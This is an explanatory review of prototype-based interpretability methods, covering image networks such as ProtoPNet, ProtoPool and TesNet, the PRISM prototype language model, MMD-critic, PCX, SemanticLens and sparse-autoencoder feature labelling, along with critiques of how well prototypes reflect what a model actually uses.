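ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes are a lot to review, and many repeat each other because the network learns yellow feathers separately for each yellow species. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduced ProtoPool, in which all 200 species share a pool of 202 prototypes. Each species has up to ten slots, and training gradually settles each slot on one prototype from the pool. In one of the paper's illustrations, two species of yellow warbler share four prototypes, and each has three of its own.

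ProtoPool also scores matches differently, by taking the prototype's highest similarity anywhere in the photograph and subtracting its average similarity across it. In one example, a prototype for striped wings has a maximum of 6.10 and an average of 0.52, so it scores 5.58. A prototype that matched the whole background would score close to zero.

ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, where each fork tests whether a prototype is present. People can read the whole path to a prediction, but it may consist mostly of prototypes the network did not find. Rymarczyk and colleagues give the example of a bird classified as a sparrow because it has no red feathers, long beak or wide wings, though many other species also lack these features. PIP-Net adds up weighted similarities as ProtoPNet does, but it can abstain when nothing in the photograph confidently matches a prototype.

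Rymarczyk and colleagues describe TesNet's embedding space as a Grassmann manifold, a mathematical space in which every point is a linear subspace, so each class can have its own subspace, spanned by its prototypes. Training pushes the prototypes towards right angles with one another. If ten prototypes are at right angles, they span ten dimensions and none repeats what another measures. But someone still has to label the directions by looking at example patches.

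### PRISM, a language model with prototypes

Most of this research concerns images. Of the 53 papers from 2019 to 2025 that Elhadri and colleagues reviewed, 42 dealt with images and two with text. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that generate text. It introduces a design called PRISM, trained in versions with up to 1.6 billion parameters.

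A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Copying ProtoPNet's final sum would require a weight for every pair of token and prototype. The largest PRISM model trained on web text has 50,259 tokens and 16,384 prototypes, so it would need about 823 million of these weights. PRISM avoids this by comparing prototypes with the model's last internal embedding, just before the model chooses a token. The prototypes then add only 26 million parameters.

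PRISM processes each position in a text as follows:

1. An ordinary language model turns the text so far into an embedding, z.
2. PRISM computes the cosine similarity between z and each prototype pᵢ. The similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. PRISM replaces negative similarities with 0.
3. It keeps the k highest similarities and sets the rest to 0. The results are the activations, aᵢ.
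4. It adds up the active prototypes, each multiplied by its activation, to get a reconstruction of the embedding: ẑ = Σ aᵢpᵢ.
5. Whatever the reconstruction misses is the residual: r = z − ẑ.
6. A matrix W turns embeddings into logits, the scores that softmax converts into a probability for each token.

Applying W to both parts of the embedding gives the formula for the logits:

ℓ = Wr + Σ aᵢWpᵢ

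For example, suppose z is (3, 4) and the prototypes are (5, 0), (0, 5) and (−5, 0). The cosine similarities are 0.6, 0.8 and −0.6, and the negative one becomes 0. If k is 2, the reconstruction is 0.6 × (5, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 5) = (3, 4), so the residual is zero. If k is 1, the reconstruction is (0, 4) and the residual is (3, 0).

The loss for training PRISM has four terms, with constants that set how much the last three count:

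| Term | What it measures | What training does to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | average of −log(probability of the actual next token) | improves predictions |
| Reconstruction | average of ‖z − Σ aᵢpᵢ‖² | shrinks the residual |
| R₁ | average over prototypes of the smallest −aᵢ at any position | pulls each prototype towards its closest embedding |
| R₂ | average over positions of the smallest −aᵢ for any prototype | pulls each embedding towards its closest prototype |

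The last two terms are meant to make the vectors prototypes rather than arbitrary directions. PRISM has no projection step, because Ley and colleagues regard each prototype as the centre of a group of similar contexts, but they do measure how close the prototypes come to real text. In a small model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the average similarity between a prototype and its closest embedding was 0.987. Without R₁ and R₂ it was 0.179, although the model predicted the next token about equally well.

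The difference shows up in individual predictions. One test sentence is about a girl who makes a "big, yummy cake" for a friend's birthday. In the model trained without R₁ and R₂, the prototype that contributed most to "cake" favoured the tokens "tiger", "gorilla", "child" and "cat". In the model trained with them, it favoured "cake", "pastry", "batter" and "dessert". Both models predicted well overall, but an overseer could make sense of only the second prototype.

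### What a PRISM prototype looks like

Ley and colleagues present each prototype on a card that combines a training context, the tokens it favours and a label. This is one of them:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prototype | P8630 |
| Label | psychological concepts |
| Training context | "Arts' educational model also aims to build a sense of" |
| Favoured tokens | purpose, belonging, ownership, identity, achievement |

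Another language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the labels from the favoured tokens and summaries of the contexts where each prototype was most active. Ley and colleagues describe the labels as lightweight summaries of surface behaviour, and P8630 supports that caution. The other context they print for it also ends in "a sense of". On this evidence, "nouns that follow 'a sense of'" would be a better label. An overseer who searched the labels to learn how the model handles psychology could instead find a prototype for a common phrase.

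The tokens on the card come from Wpᵢ, which is the same in every context. The activation scales a prototype's contribution but can't change the order in which the prototype ranks the tokens. For example, one card for place names has the context "The Riverwalk in San" and favours the tokens "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio", in that order. The River Walk is in San Antonio. If the model correctly predicts "Antonio" there, other prototypes or the residual must have raised it above "Francisco".

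Ley and colleagues explain a full prediction using a story in which a boy learns that broken things can be fixed "with a little" something. One prototype raises "bit", another "help" and "fix", a third "love" and "care", and a fourth "help", "love" and "patience". The figure combines the other 12 active prototypes in a single column. According to the caption, that column also includes the residual, though the main text describes the residual as a separate term. If the caption is right, readers cannot tell how much of this prediction the prototypes explain.

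### Whether PRISM predicts through its prototypes

PRISM's formula supports a weaker claim than Ley and colleagues' statement that the model "forms each prediction" from a sparse mixture of prototypes. Since the residual is defined as z − ẑ, adding it to the reconstruction ẑ always gives z, so the logits always equal Wz. Replacing every prototype in a trained PRISM model with random numbers would leave the logits exactly the same, because the residual would change to compensate. The same replacement would ruin ProtoPNet's predictions, because its final sum uses only the prototype scores.

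For the same reason, moving a prototype cannot reduce the cross-entropy for a given embedding, so prediction errors do not train the prototypes directly, but the other three loss terms do. Because those terms depend on z, they also train the rest of the model, which gives the prototypes an indirect influence on predictions. Ley and colleagues found that embeddings in PRISM's later layers already predicted which positions would share prototypes, and did so much better than embeddings in the corresponding layers of an ordinary model.

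Whether the prototypes explain a particular prediction therefore depends on the residual. Suppose the model is choosing between tokens A and B:

| Source of the logit | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Residual | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.2 |

An overseer who read only the prototypes would expect A, but the model chooses B. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and the prototypes' contributions nearly cancel out, which puts A ahead by just 0.1. The residual is small compared with those contributions, but it shifts the difference by 0.3 towards B and so decides the outcome.

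Ley and colleagues report that prototypes provide 94.1% of the positive support for the correct token in a TinyStories model. By that measure, the prototypes in the example would account for about 91% of B's logit (2.0 out of 2.2), even though they favour A. So the residual can decide the prediction even when the prototypes' share is high. The paper also lists a residual share of 14.7% for a model with the same settings. The two percentages add up to more than 100%, so they must measure different things.

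A better test is to remove each part and measure how much worse the model predicts. In the TinyStories model with 16 active prototypes, removing the prototypes raised the cross-entropy by 8.076, so the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 3,200 (geometric mean). Removing the residual raised the cross-entropy by 0.636, so the probability fell by a factor of about 1.9. Ley and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions on these stories depend mostly on the prototypes.

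That conclusion is reasonable as far as it goes. Training makes the prototypes reconstruct as much of the embedding as they can, so removing the reconstruction was bound to do great damage. The 0.636 is more informative for an overseer, because it measures how much worse the model would predict if it had only the part that people can read. Keeping more prototypes active reduces this loss:

| Active prototypes | Rise in cross-entropy without the residual | Factor by which the correct token's probability falls |
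|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.951 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 0.636 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 0.364 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 0.196 | 1.2 |

An overseer would then have 64 contributions to read for every token. The contributions also become less specific, because the active prototypes on average rank the correct token much lower when 64 are active than when eight are.

The removal test supports the claim that a few vectors account for most of the prediction, but it doesn't show that resemblance to training examples matters. The model trained without R₁ and R₂ gave almost the same results, with rises of 7.921 and 0.610, although its vectors were far from real text. Evidence that those few vectors stand for recognisable groups of contexts has to come from the similarity measurements and the cards.

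Ley and colleagues report these removal results only for models with 124 million parameters trained on children's stories. For the models trained on web text, they report reconstruction errors between 0.059 and 0.087. Their error formula does not divide by the size of the embedding, so readers cannot tell from these figures what fraction of the embedding is missing. Even a small missing fraction could matter, because a short residual can still point in the direction that separates two close tokens.

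An overseer with access to the model could check this directly by calculating the logits from the prototypes alone and seeing whether the same token still scores highest. Doing this over many texts would show how often the prototypes account for the model's choice and which predictions need another explanation. A stricter alternative is to remove the residual from the model permanently. The prototypes would then be a built-in explanation in the same sense as ProtoPNet's. Performance might suffer less than the removal test suggests, because a model trained without the residual could adapt to its absence.

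### What training the prototypes with the model adds

Ley and colleagues got worse results on TinyStories when they fitted prototypes to an already trained model than when they trained everything together. They tested this because PRISM's output never depends on its prototypes, so in principle they could be added later. They kept the trained model's main network fixed and trained the prototypes and the output matrix, in some versions with a small extra layer. The prototypes then accounted for between 60% and 72% of the support for the correct token, compared with 94.1% when everything was trained together. The average similarity between a prototype and its closest embedding was at most 0.473, compared with 0.987.

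This is the paper's best evidence for including prototypes from the start. It shows that, at least under this procedure, ordinary training doesn't produce embeddings that a small set of prototypes can represent well. But the network could barely change while the prototypes were being fitted, and Ley and colleagues did not report results from retraining an entire finished model with the same losses.

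They also used the prototypes to correct answers to multiple-choice questions. They froze the 1.6-billion-parameter model and trained a small controller that adjusts each answer's score according to the active prototypes. On a question about what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED bulb, the controller changed the answer from "white light" to "heat" by suppressing a prototype for colour and boosting prototypes for electricity and heat. On average, this method raised accuracy more with prototypes than with a sparse autoencoder.

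The experiment shows that the activations contain information about the right answers and that people can inspect a correction made with them. It does not show that the colour prototype caused the original mistake. The controller learned its adjustments from questions with known answers and added them to the model's original scores, so it could have found a useful correction without identifying the source of the error. Ley and colleagues tried to remove unwanted content by suppressing prototypes during generation, and that method has the same ambiguity.

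Ley and colleagues built PRISM mainly to trace outputs to training data. Because each position activates only a few prototypes, they can store a short record for every training example and search the records quickly. Their method was 470 times as fast as EK-FAC, an established method, on the same hardware. The two methods' rankings of influential examples overlapped substantially, though neither ranking is known to be correct. Ley and colleagues note that their method describes a fixed model, whereas people often want to know what would change if they retrained the model without some of the data.

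The PRISM paper reports two other limits. PRISM explains one token at a time and does not yet explain whole passages or trace them to particular documents. Its prototypes are also only in the output layer, so they expose only the final stage of the computation. In the bulb example, a person can see that a colour prototype was active and which tokens it favoured, but not why the earlier layers activated it. Those layers are as hard to interpret as those of an ordinary network.

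## The case for extracting prototypes from a finished model

Ley and colleagues could build prototypes into PRISM because they trained it themselves. Most overseers face a model that somebody else has trained without prototypes and that people may already be using.

With post hoc methods, the overseer runs the model on many inputs, records how it represents them, and looks for examples that summarise those representations. If the first summary is poor, the overseer can make another without retraining the model. But most of these methods need access to the model's internals, which developers may not give to outsiders.

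### Prototypes and criticisms

People tend to over-generalise from typical examples. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, therefore propose showing two sets of real examples: prototypes, which together resemble the data as a whole, and "criticisms", which come from the parts of the data that the prototypes represent worst. Their method, MMD-critic, is named after the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of items differ.

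The method needs a similarity score k(x, y), which is close to 1 for near-identical items and close to 0 for very different ones. Jitkrittum (2017), in lecture slides about the paper, gives the objective for choosing a set S of prototypes from n items:

J(S) = (2 / n|S|) Σᵢ Σⱼ∈S k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (1 / |S|²) Σᵢ∈S Σⱼ∈S k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first term rewards prototypes that resemble many items, and the second penalises prototypes that resemble each other. The program adds one prototype at a time, always the one that raises J most. Under some conditions on k, this reaches at least 63% of the best possible score.

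Suppose a collection has four pasta recipes, four curries and two brownies, and k is 1 for two recipes of the same kind and 0 otherwise. As a pair of prototypes, a pasta and a curry score 0.3, a pasta and a brownie 0.1, and two pastas −0.2. The method picks the pasta and the curry, so the overseer would not learn from the prototypes that the collection contains brownies.

To find what the prototypes miss, the program computes a witness function for each remaining item:

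f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/|S|) Σⱼ∈S k(x, xⱼ)

The value of f for an item is its average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. It equals 0.2 for a brownie and −0.1 for a pasta or a curry. The criticisms are the items with the largest |f|, with a bonus for choosing items that differ from one another, so the first is a brownie.

Because the rule ignores the sign of f, it can also pick items that the prototypes over-represent. If the collection had eight pastas, one curry and one brownie, with a single pasta as the prototype, f would be −0.2 for the other pastas and 0.1 for the curry and the brownie, so the first "criticism" would be another pasta. An overseer should check the sign before treating a criticism as an unusual case.

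Kim and colleagues applied the method to photographs of dogs, using embeddings from a trained image network to measure similarity. The criticisms included a black-and-white picture and dogs in motion for one breed, and dogs in costumes for another. Because the network's embeddings determine which photographs count as similar, the result partly describes the network. But it describes only how the network represents the photographs, and later layers may use just part of that information.

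They also ran a pilot study in which participants assigned a new photograph to one of six groups of a similar animal, such as red foxes and kit foxes. Jitkrittum reproduces the results:

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| The same number of random images | 55% | 1.31 |
| 100 images per species | 56% | 1.86 |

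Participants did much better with selected images than with random ones, and seeing far more images did not help. The evidence for adding criticisms is thin. The paper reports four participants with 18 scored questions each, but Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's own slides (2016) list only three participants. If the questions were split equally among the four conditions, the gap between the first two rows is about two answers. One peer reviewer for NIPS (2016), the conference that published the paper, noted that randomly chosen criticisms might have helped just as much. Another objected that the paper does not compare the method with existing ways of finding outliers.

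One participant said that criticisms made it easier to find the defining features in the prototypes, which is a plausible reason why criticisms might help. For example, a black-and-white photograph among the members of a breed suggests that colour isn't essential to the group. Criticisms can thus partly substitute for a feature subspace, although the overseer has to infer which features matter.

### Prototypes of how a network reaches a prediction

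An embedding also contains information that makes no difference to the prediction. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) filter it out in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* by computing prototypes from relevance scores. A neuron's relevance is its contribution to the score for a class. One simple way to calculate it is to multiply the neuron's activation by how much the class score rises per unit of activation, so a neuron with an activation of 2 that adds 3 points per unit has a relevance of 6.

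Their method, prototypical concept-based explanations or PCX, works as follows:

1. Run the network on the training images of one class and record the relevance of every neuron in a chosen layer. Each image now has a list of relevances, ν.
2. Fit a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters to these lists.
3. Use the centre of each cluster, μ, as a prototype, and show people the training image closest to it.
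4. For a new image, calculate ν − μ to see which neurons contribute more or less than usual.

Dreyer and colleagues treat each neuron as a concept and interpret it by looking at the images in which it is most relevant. In one of their examples, the network correctly identifies a flamingo, but "water" contributes more than usual and "red colour" less. Suppose the prototype has relevances of 4 for red and 2 for water, and the new photograph has 1 and 6. The differences are −3 for red and +4 for water. If the standard deviation across the training photographs is 1 for red and 4 for water, the drop in red is more unusual than the rise in water. The Gaussian clusters capture this variation, which the differences alone would not show.

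A PCX prototype therefore describes a typical way the model reaches a class, and one class can have several. To check whether these prototypes reflect the model's computation, Dreyer and colleagues switched off the neurons most relevant in the nearest prototype. In all three networks they tested, this lowered the class score somewhat more than switching off neurons picked by activation alone.

The prototypes exposed several problems in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For the class "carton", the most characteristic concept was a grey Chinese watermark across the whole image. Other prototypes showed tigers in the class "tiger cat" and buses in the class "passenger car", which the data set had mislabeled. Low-resolution training images had also produced a concept for blur. The network classified a blurry photograph from an unrelated data set as "Windsor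 tie", and PCX showed that the photograph resembled the prototype mainly in its blur.

In the carton example, the watermark is part of the typical case, so a check that flags only unusual predictions would let every watermarked carton through. But someone who looked at the prototype could see the fault.

The number of prototypes affects which subgroups people find. The "carton" class contained photographs of cats sitting in cartons, and the network had learned to treat cat features as evidence for a carton. With few prototypes, these images appeared only as a cluster of outliers. They got their own prototype when Dreyer and colleagues increased the number. But with more prototypes, the prototypes changed more when the researchers refitted the method on different parts of the data. An overseer who sees a clean set of prototypes should try a larger number before concluding that the class has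 no hidden subgroups.

### Searching a network's components

With PCX, somebody still has to work out what each neuron's images show. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) use a second model for this in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. They compare neural networks with aeroplanes, whose engineers know what each part is for, and want overseers to be able to inspect networks part by part too.

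SemanticLens collects the images that activate a neuron most strongly and crops them to the relevant region. It then embeds them with CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space, and averages the embeddings. About 30 images per neuron are enough for a stable average. Because text shares this space, people can search for a concept by typing a word. A neuron's score for "palm tree" is its average embedding's cosine similarity to that phrase minus its similarity to an empty phrase.

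The same embeddings let people compare models. Dreyer and colleagues found that one image network used the same mop-like concept for mops and for the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. A more extensively trained network had a separate concept for the dog. Few people would have thought to check for a category that combines mops and Komondors.

To audit a class, Dreyer and colleagues list concepts that should count towards it and concepts that should not. They then score every neuron against both lists and record how relevant the neuron is to the class. For "ox", the valid concepts included curved horns and a wide muzzle. Some relevant neurons at first matched no text label, and manual inspection linked them to palm trees, watermarks and, in the paper's words, "Indian person". Many of the ox photographs in the data set show farmers ploughing fields.

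They then generated images that contained these features but no ox. When an image had only one of the features, real ox photographs almost always got a higher ox score. When the images combined an Indian person, a cart and palm trees, the network ranked "ox" among its top five classes for over half of them, though a real ox photograph still scored higher about 91% of the time. The spurious features therefore affect the output, but they don't usually outweigh the evidence of an actual ox.

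Each of 26 further ImageNet classes had relevant neurons that matched no valid concept. These neurons responded to things such as snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and an "Afro-American person" for "steel drum". How serious this is depends on how the network is used. Snow is reasonable context for a shovel, but a network that uses someone's race as evidence of a steel drum could lead to unfair treatment in other applications. Dreyer and colleagues ran the generated-image test only for "ox", so for the other classes the audit shows where to look for errors but not how often the network makes them.

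The most informative audit was of a network trained to detect melanoma, a skin cancer. It had learned features that dermatologists use, such as irregular streaks. But red skin and blue plasters counted strongly as evidence against melanoma, and rulers counted slightly in favour. To repair the network, Dreyer and colleagues tried removing 40 neurons they had labelled as spurious, out of 512 in the second-to-last layer. They separately tried retraining the network on images with plasters, rulers and red tints added at random.

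Both repairs raised accuracy on images without these artefacts. But when the test images were tinted red, the network with 40 neurons removed still lost more than 20% of its accuracy on harmless lesions, and only retraining greatly reduced the problem. The labels were good enough to identify what to retrain against, but they evidently missed some parts of the network that respond to red skin. This may be because other neurons respond to red skin weakly, so it never appears among their strongest examples.

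### Directions from a sparse autoencoder

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, which makes its examples hard to describe. A sparse autoencoder's learned directions are meant to be easier to describe. Together they approximate the original embedding, h:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f is that direction's activation for the input. Training keeps most activations at zero, so only a few directions describe any one input. Researchers usually call the directions "features", but they are not input features such as ingredients.

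To describe a direction, people collect the texts on which its activation is highest and ask what they have in common. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o suggest a category from the most strongly activated tokens, and human experts made the final choice. The result resembles the description of a cluster in the Bayesian Case Model:

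| Part of the description | Bayesian Case Model | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | one real item | the texts with the highest activation |
| Defining features | a feature subspace, such as beer, chili powder and tomato | a direction in the embedding space |
| Label | none, unless a person adds one | a phrase from a person or another model |

The direction is the weakest counterpart, because people can't read it the way they read a list of ingredients. Highlighting the tokens on which the direction is active recovers some of what such a list would show. But a token's activation also depends on the words before it, and the highlighting doesn't show which of those words affected it.

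A sparse autoencoder can describe any layer of a finished model, whereas PRISM's prototypes describe only the final stage of the computation. The categories it finds can be very specific. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows directions that respond to mentions of two Nintendo consoles, to discussion of hostages, and to the first number in a sports score. Another direction was active when the classifier mistook science and technology articles for business ones, and an overseer would want to find categories like this. Other directions in the paper are spurious or hard to interpret.

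### Testing the directions and their labels

He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested in *Sparse Readout Prism* whether such directions carry over to new text. They fitted their autoencoder not to embeddings but to a language model's output matrix, which turns embeddings into logits. Each token has one row in this matrix, so "bug" has the same row whether it means an insect or a software fault. The autoencoder splits the row into directions that contribute different amounts to the token's logit in different contexts.

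For example, after "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit for "bug" was 20.37 higher than the logit for "insect". The directions contributed 20.43 to this difference and the residual contributed −0.06. The largest contributions came from directions whose top tokens concerned software defects. Across six models, the directions gave the right sign and an error below half the true difference in 72% to 81% of comparisons. This is a lenient test, and the directions still failed it in 19% to 28% of comparisons.

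He et al. tested word senses using sentences in which people had marked the meaning of an ambiguous word. For each meaning, they chose the eight directions whose contributions best distinguished it in one set of sentences, then used those directions to identify the meaning in new sentences. Accuracy was between 80% and 92% for three models, but fell to about 41% when they shuffled the meaning labels in the first set.

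This is good evidence that the directions track real differences in meaning, but not that the labels are right, because the test used only the directions' numbers and contributions. The same applies when Mai and colleagues reduce a model's tendency to see conspiracies in ambiguous events by adding a combination of directions to its embeddings, because the adjustment would work just as well if every direction were mislabeled.

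A direction's label has to be tested separately. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model as a judge in two stages. The judge first reads a label and several texts that activate the direction, and decides whether the label fits each text. It then rates from 1 to 5 how consistent the highlighted tokens are across the texts, with instructions to reject directions that mix unrelated meanings. The instructions also warn against vague labels such as "things" or "important words", which would fit almost anything.

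A label can pass this test without identifying which direction it describes. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 directions that people had labeled by hand for an earlier project. They have only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the directions share a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covers 101 of them. On average, someone who knows a direction's label is about as uncertain which direction it is as if they were choosing among seven equally likely ones.

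People wrote the labels in that analysis, so it does not measure how well language models would label features, although the paper argues that models would be no more careful or varied. How much shared labels matter also depends on the task. An overseer checking whether a model represents plural nouns at all needs only one match, but an overseer trying to switch off the direction behind a particular mistake would have 101 candidates.

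### What the strongest examples leave out

Critics of this approach object that the top examples show only what activates a direction most strongly. Suppose somebody labels a direction "desserts" because its 20 strongest texts are all recipes for cakes and puddings. Most of its activity could still come from moderate responses to texts about glazed ham, ketchup and sweet-and-sour pork, which the label doesn't cover.

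The remedy is to sample from every level of activation and to test the label on texts that nobody used to write it. The results for the dessert direction might look like this:

| Texts given to the judge | Number out of 20 that fit "desserts" |
|---|---|
| Strongest activation | 20 |
| Moderate activation | 9 |
| Weak activation | 3 |
| No activation | 6 |

A test on the first row alone would give the label a perfect score. The second and third rows show that the label is too narrow, and the last row shows that it is also too broad, because the direction doesn't activate on some desserts, perhaps fruit salads and cheese boards. "Added sugar" would be a better guess, and the overseer could test it the same way on new texts. A judge who sees only texts that activate the direction, as in *SAEVerbalizer*'s first stage, can't discover that a label also fits many texts that don't activate it.

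This objection applies less to PCX, because its prototypes come from the centre of a cluster. People could also run MMD-critic on all the inputs that activate a direction. The prototypes would then show what ordinarily activates the direction, and the criticisms would show some of the cases the label is most likely to miss.

Even with wider sampling, the results can depend on which data researchers choose. He et al. studied tools that researchers fit to a collection of text and then use to translate a model's intermediate embeddings into tokens. On one model, a tool fitted to English and one fitted to Chinese gave different top tokens from the same embeddings for 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two tools fitted to different texts in the same language disagreed on at most 10% of prompts. An overseer who looked only at the English tool could mistake a property of the fitting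 texts for a property of the model.

The other objection is that a learned direction may not match any coherent group of inputs. Autoencoder training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active directions, and a direction can help with that without meaning anything to a person. The directions also vary between training runs. He and colleagues trained several autoencoders on the same output matrix and looked at which tokens two of them grouped together. A third autoencoder recovered 72% to 75% of those tokens, compared with at most 49% for a simpler method that looks for neighbouring rows. So the runs find much of the same structure but can divide it differently, and a direction with a clear label in one run may be spread over several in another.

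Researchers can discard directions that fail a coherence test. This improves the average quality of the labels, but the model still uses whatever the discarded directions represented. SemanticLens is more useful for oversight because it puts neurons that match neither list in a separate group for people to inspect and shows how relevant each one is. In the ox audit, the palm trees and watermarks first turned up among the unlabeled neurons.

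## The case against: prototypes can misdescribe what the model uses

An overseer who judges a category by its prototype assumes that the example shown matches what the model computes, and that they see in it the same thing the model responds to. The explanation can still look sensible if either assumption is wrong.

Suppose a ProtoPNet identifies a red-bellied woodpecker and displays a rectangle around the bird's head, beside a picture of another woodpecker's head. If the score depended partly on the tree trunk outside the rectangle, the display is wrong. If the score depended on how the camera rendered the feathers and not on their colour, the rectangle marks the right area, but the overseer may assume the network used colour. In both cases, the overseer would see the same display that a network that recognises red heads would produce.

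Building prototypes into a network doesn't rule out either failure. Sceptics accept that ProtoPNet adds up the same scores it displays, but they doubt that people can tell from the pictures next to the scores what the scores measure.

### Patches that look alike but are far apart

People can follow a ProtoPNet's explanation only if the patches it scores as similar are the same ones they see as similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* using JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail.

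They picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and heavily compressed only the photographs of those species, a change people can barely see. They then trained three ProtoPNets on the photographs, each built on a different convolutional network. For each compressed test photograph that a network classified correctly, they compared the best-matching prototype's score with the same prototype's score on the uncompressed original.

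In the paper's printed examples, the scores drop sharply and other prototypes often score highest instead. The paper gives no average, and its examples were chosen to show the effect, so they don't show how common it is. The accuracy figures are better evidence. The networks classified 80% to 82% of test photographs correctly when photographs of the same 100 species were compressed as in training, but only 45% to 50% when no photographs were compressed. Photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the whole loss came from the species whose photographs had been compressed in training. If each species had about the same number of test photographs, accuracy on those species fell by 63 to 72 percentage points.

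In the training data, compression was a reliable sign that a bird belonged to one of 100 species, so the networks learned to use it. Two patches could be close in embedding space partly because both were compressed, while patches that looked the same to a person could be far apart. Closeness in embedding space reflects whatever differences were useful in training, whether or not people can see them. An overseer looking at two matching heads would have had no reason to suspect that compression contributed to the match.

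Hoffmann and colleagues planted this spurious feature deliberately, and ordinary image networks are also sensitive to compression. The experiment still counts against prototypes because the built-in explanation did not reveal the fault. Something similar could happen by accident if, say, a hospital's images of one disease came mostly from one scanner. Hoffmann and colleagues are most concerned about medical images, where a bad match is harder to spot than in images of birds. Elhadri and colleagues also cite a study in which people's judgements of similarity clearly differed from a prototype network's, even without compression.

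Compressing each training photograph with a 50% chance largely removed the problem. Accuracy was then about 75% to 78% on both test sets, and the prototype scores still changed, but much less erratically. However, developers can only use this remedy for features they have already thought of.

Hoffmann and colleagues were able to change which matches a ProtoPNet displayed while its predictions stayed correct. People who want a network to pass inspection may therefore also be able to make its explanations look more reassuring than they should.

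### Why the highlighted patch may not be what mattered

ProtoPNet's rectangles depend on the assumption that each position in its 7 × 7 grid describes the corresponding part of the photograph. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues argue in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) that this assumption is usually false.

A convolutional layer computes each of its outputs from a small window of the layer before it. If the windows are 3 × 3, an output of the first layer depends on 3 × 3 pixels, one in the second on 5 × 5, and one in the third on 7 × 7. Most networks also shrink the grid between some layers, which makes these regions grow faster. In most networks used for part-prototype models, each position in the final grid can depend on every pixel in the photograph. The lowest average Carmichael and colleagues found was about 70% of the photograph, but the display marks only the top 5%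 of values.

They add that swapping the grid's rows and columns would break the link between grid positions and places in the photograph. ProtoPNet would still make the same predictions, because it uses each prototype's best score anywhere in the grid, but the rectangles would move to the wrong places. So accurate predictions are no evidence that the rectangles are accurate.

Distant pixels can affect a position, but the effect may be very small. Sacha, Jura and colleagues measured it in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023). For each test photograph, they took the best-matching prototype and left everything inside its rectangle untouched. They then searched for small changes to the rest of the photograph that would lower the prototype's score. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the rectangle, no such change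 could lower it.

ProtoPNet's scores fell by 23.7% on average. A fall of that size would lower the score for the woodpecker's head from 6.499 to about 4.96, most of the way to the wing's score of 4.392. The rectangles also moved. The table gives results for four networks, before and after extra training that Sacha and colleagues designed to fix the problem. The shift is the share of the old and new rectangles' combined area that only one of them covers.

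| Network | Fall in score | Fall after extra training | Shift of rectangle | Shift after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 24.0% | 8.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 31.8% | 30.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 20.7% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 16.0% | 9.0% |

These figures come from changes that a program searched for, and an ordinary change of background would probably have less effect. On the other hand, Sacha and colleagues drew their rectangles around the top 10% of values instead of the top 5%, which left less of the photograph to change.

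The extra training has two parts. One passes each photograph through the network a second time with everything outside the highlighted area blanked out, and penalises any resulting change in the prototype's similarity map. The other hides random rectangles in the training photographs. Together they nearly eliminated the fall in ProtoPNet's scores without lowering its accuracy, but they hardly helped ProtoPool. Sacha and colleagues suggest this may be because ProtoPool uses a different scoring rule.

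TesNet did best from the start, but its linear subspaces don't seem to explain why. When Sacha and colleagues removed the training terms that shape those subspaces, TesNet did about as well as before. They think its advantage comes from measuring similarity by projecting patches onto prototypes instead of by the distance between them.

Carmichael and colleagues propose a different fix. They limit how much of the photograph can affect each grid position, and calculate the exact region from the network's structure. Overseers can then be sure that nothing outside that region affected the score, but they still don't know which pixels inside it did.

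Another option is to keep the network and improve how the image regions behind a prototype's score are highlighted. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) traced each score back through the network to individual pixels. They tested this method by adding noise outside the highlighted region and measuring how much the scores and locations changed. It worked best on PIP-Net, less well on ProtoPNet and worst on ProtoPool, so better highlighting helps only with some networks.

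Text models can have the same problem. PRISM's embeddings depend on the whole text so far, but its cards show only a few words of context. If a prototype responds to the subject of the previous paragraph, the card will not reveal it.

### Prototypes that mix several concepts

Even a rectangle in the right place can contain several things. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce prototypes from a network trained on house prices. Each rectangle covers several elements of a neighbourhood, so an overseer can't tell from the rectangle which ones the network associates with expensive houses.

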